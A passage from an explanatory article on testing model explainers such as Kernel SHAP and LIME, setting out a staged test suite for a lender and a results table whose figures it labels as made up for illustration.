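The same paper gives a useful procedure for reporting disagreement between two explainers. Researchers first check that both explain the same output in the same feature units, then that they share a baseline and a definition of an absent feature. Next they measure each explainer's sampling error against a run with many more samples. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a substantive disagreement. The gap between gradients and SHAP on HELOC would fail the second check, since the two methods measure different things.

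### A specification for the suite

The lender can put these rules together in a suite that runs the inexpensive tests first, so that only explainers that pass them reach human participants:

1. Publish the domains, readers, definition of importance, number of reasons shown, main metrics and minimum standards. Choose the explainers' settings on separate data.
2. Run the controls through every metric. The random explainer should score at chance, and an explainer that always names an irrelevant feature should fail on fidelity. Replace any metric that gets this wrong.
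3. Run the sanity check with random model weights and drop any explainer that fails it.
4. Run the tests below in order, for each domain and demographic group.

| Test | Design | Controls | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, known answer | Real applicants' data with a formula as the model | Random, average importances | Better top-two agreement than both |
| Fidelity, real model | Remove the top two features, using five trained models | Random, average importances | Larger drop in output than both |
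| Re-query stability | 200 people, 10 runs each, equal model queries | Random | Chance-corrected Jaccard index of at least 0.80 |
| Sparsity | Fidelity at every length from one to ten features | Random order at each length | None |
| Comprehension | Predict the model's output for new cases | No explanation | Higher accuracy than the control group |

"Average importances" is the constant explainer that gives everyone the model's average attributions. "Better" means the whole 95% interval for the difference is on the side of zero that indicates improvement. Sparsity has no minimum because the lender has already fixed the number of reasons.

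The 0.80 limit is a judgement each organisation has to make for itself. With two reasons chosen from 20 features, this limit allows one reason to change in about 28% of pairs of runs. A lender that finds that rate too high should set a stricter limit before it sees any results.

The final table could look like this. **All the numbers are made up for illustration.** Fidelity is the normalised drop in output on the real model, and the ± figures are 95% intervals.

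| Domain and readers | Explainer | Fidelity, two reasons | Features holding 80% of the weight | Re-query stability | Comprehension gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, applicants | Kernel SHAP | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 9 ± 7 points | Pass |
| | LIME | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 6 of 20 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | Not tested | Fails on stability |
| | Average importances | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 4 of 20 | 1.00 | Not tested | Control |
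| | Random | 0.00 | 11 of 20 | 0.00 | Not tested | Control |
| Medicine, doctors | Kernel SHAP | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 6 of 15 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 4 ± 11 points | Undecided |
| | LIME | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 7 of 15 | Not tested | Not tested | Fails on fidelity |
| | Average importances | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 5 of 15 | 1.00 | Not tested | Control |
| | Random | 0.00 | 9 of 15 | 0.00 | Not tested | Control |

On these numbers, the lender could use Kernel SHAP for its refusal letters, while a hospital would need to recruit more doctors before deciding. LIME fails in both domains, for different reasons. It is too unstable for credit, though more samples might fix that, and in medicine it does little better than a single list of average importances. The table doesn't give each explainer an overall score because that would hide this difference.
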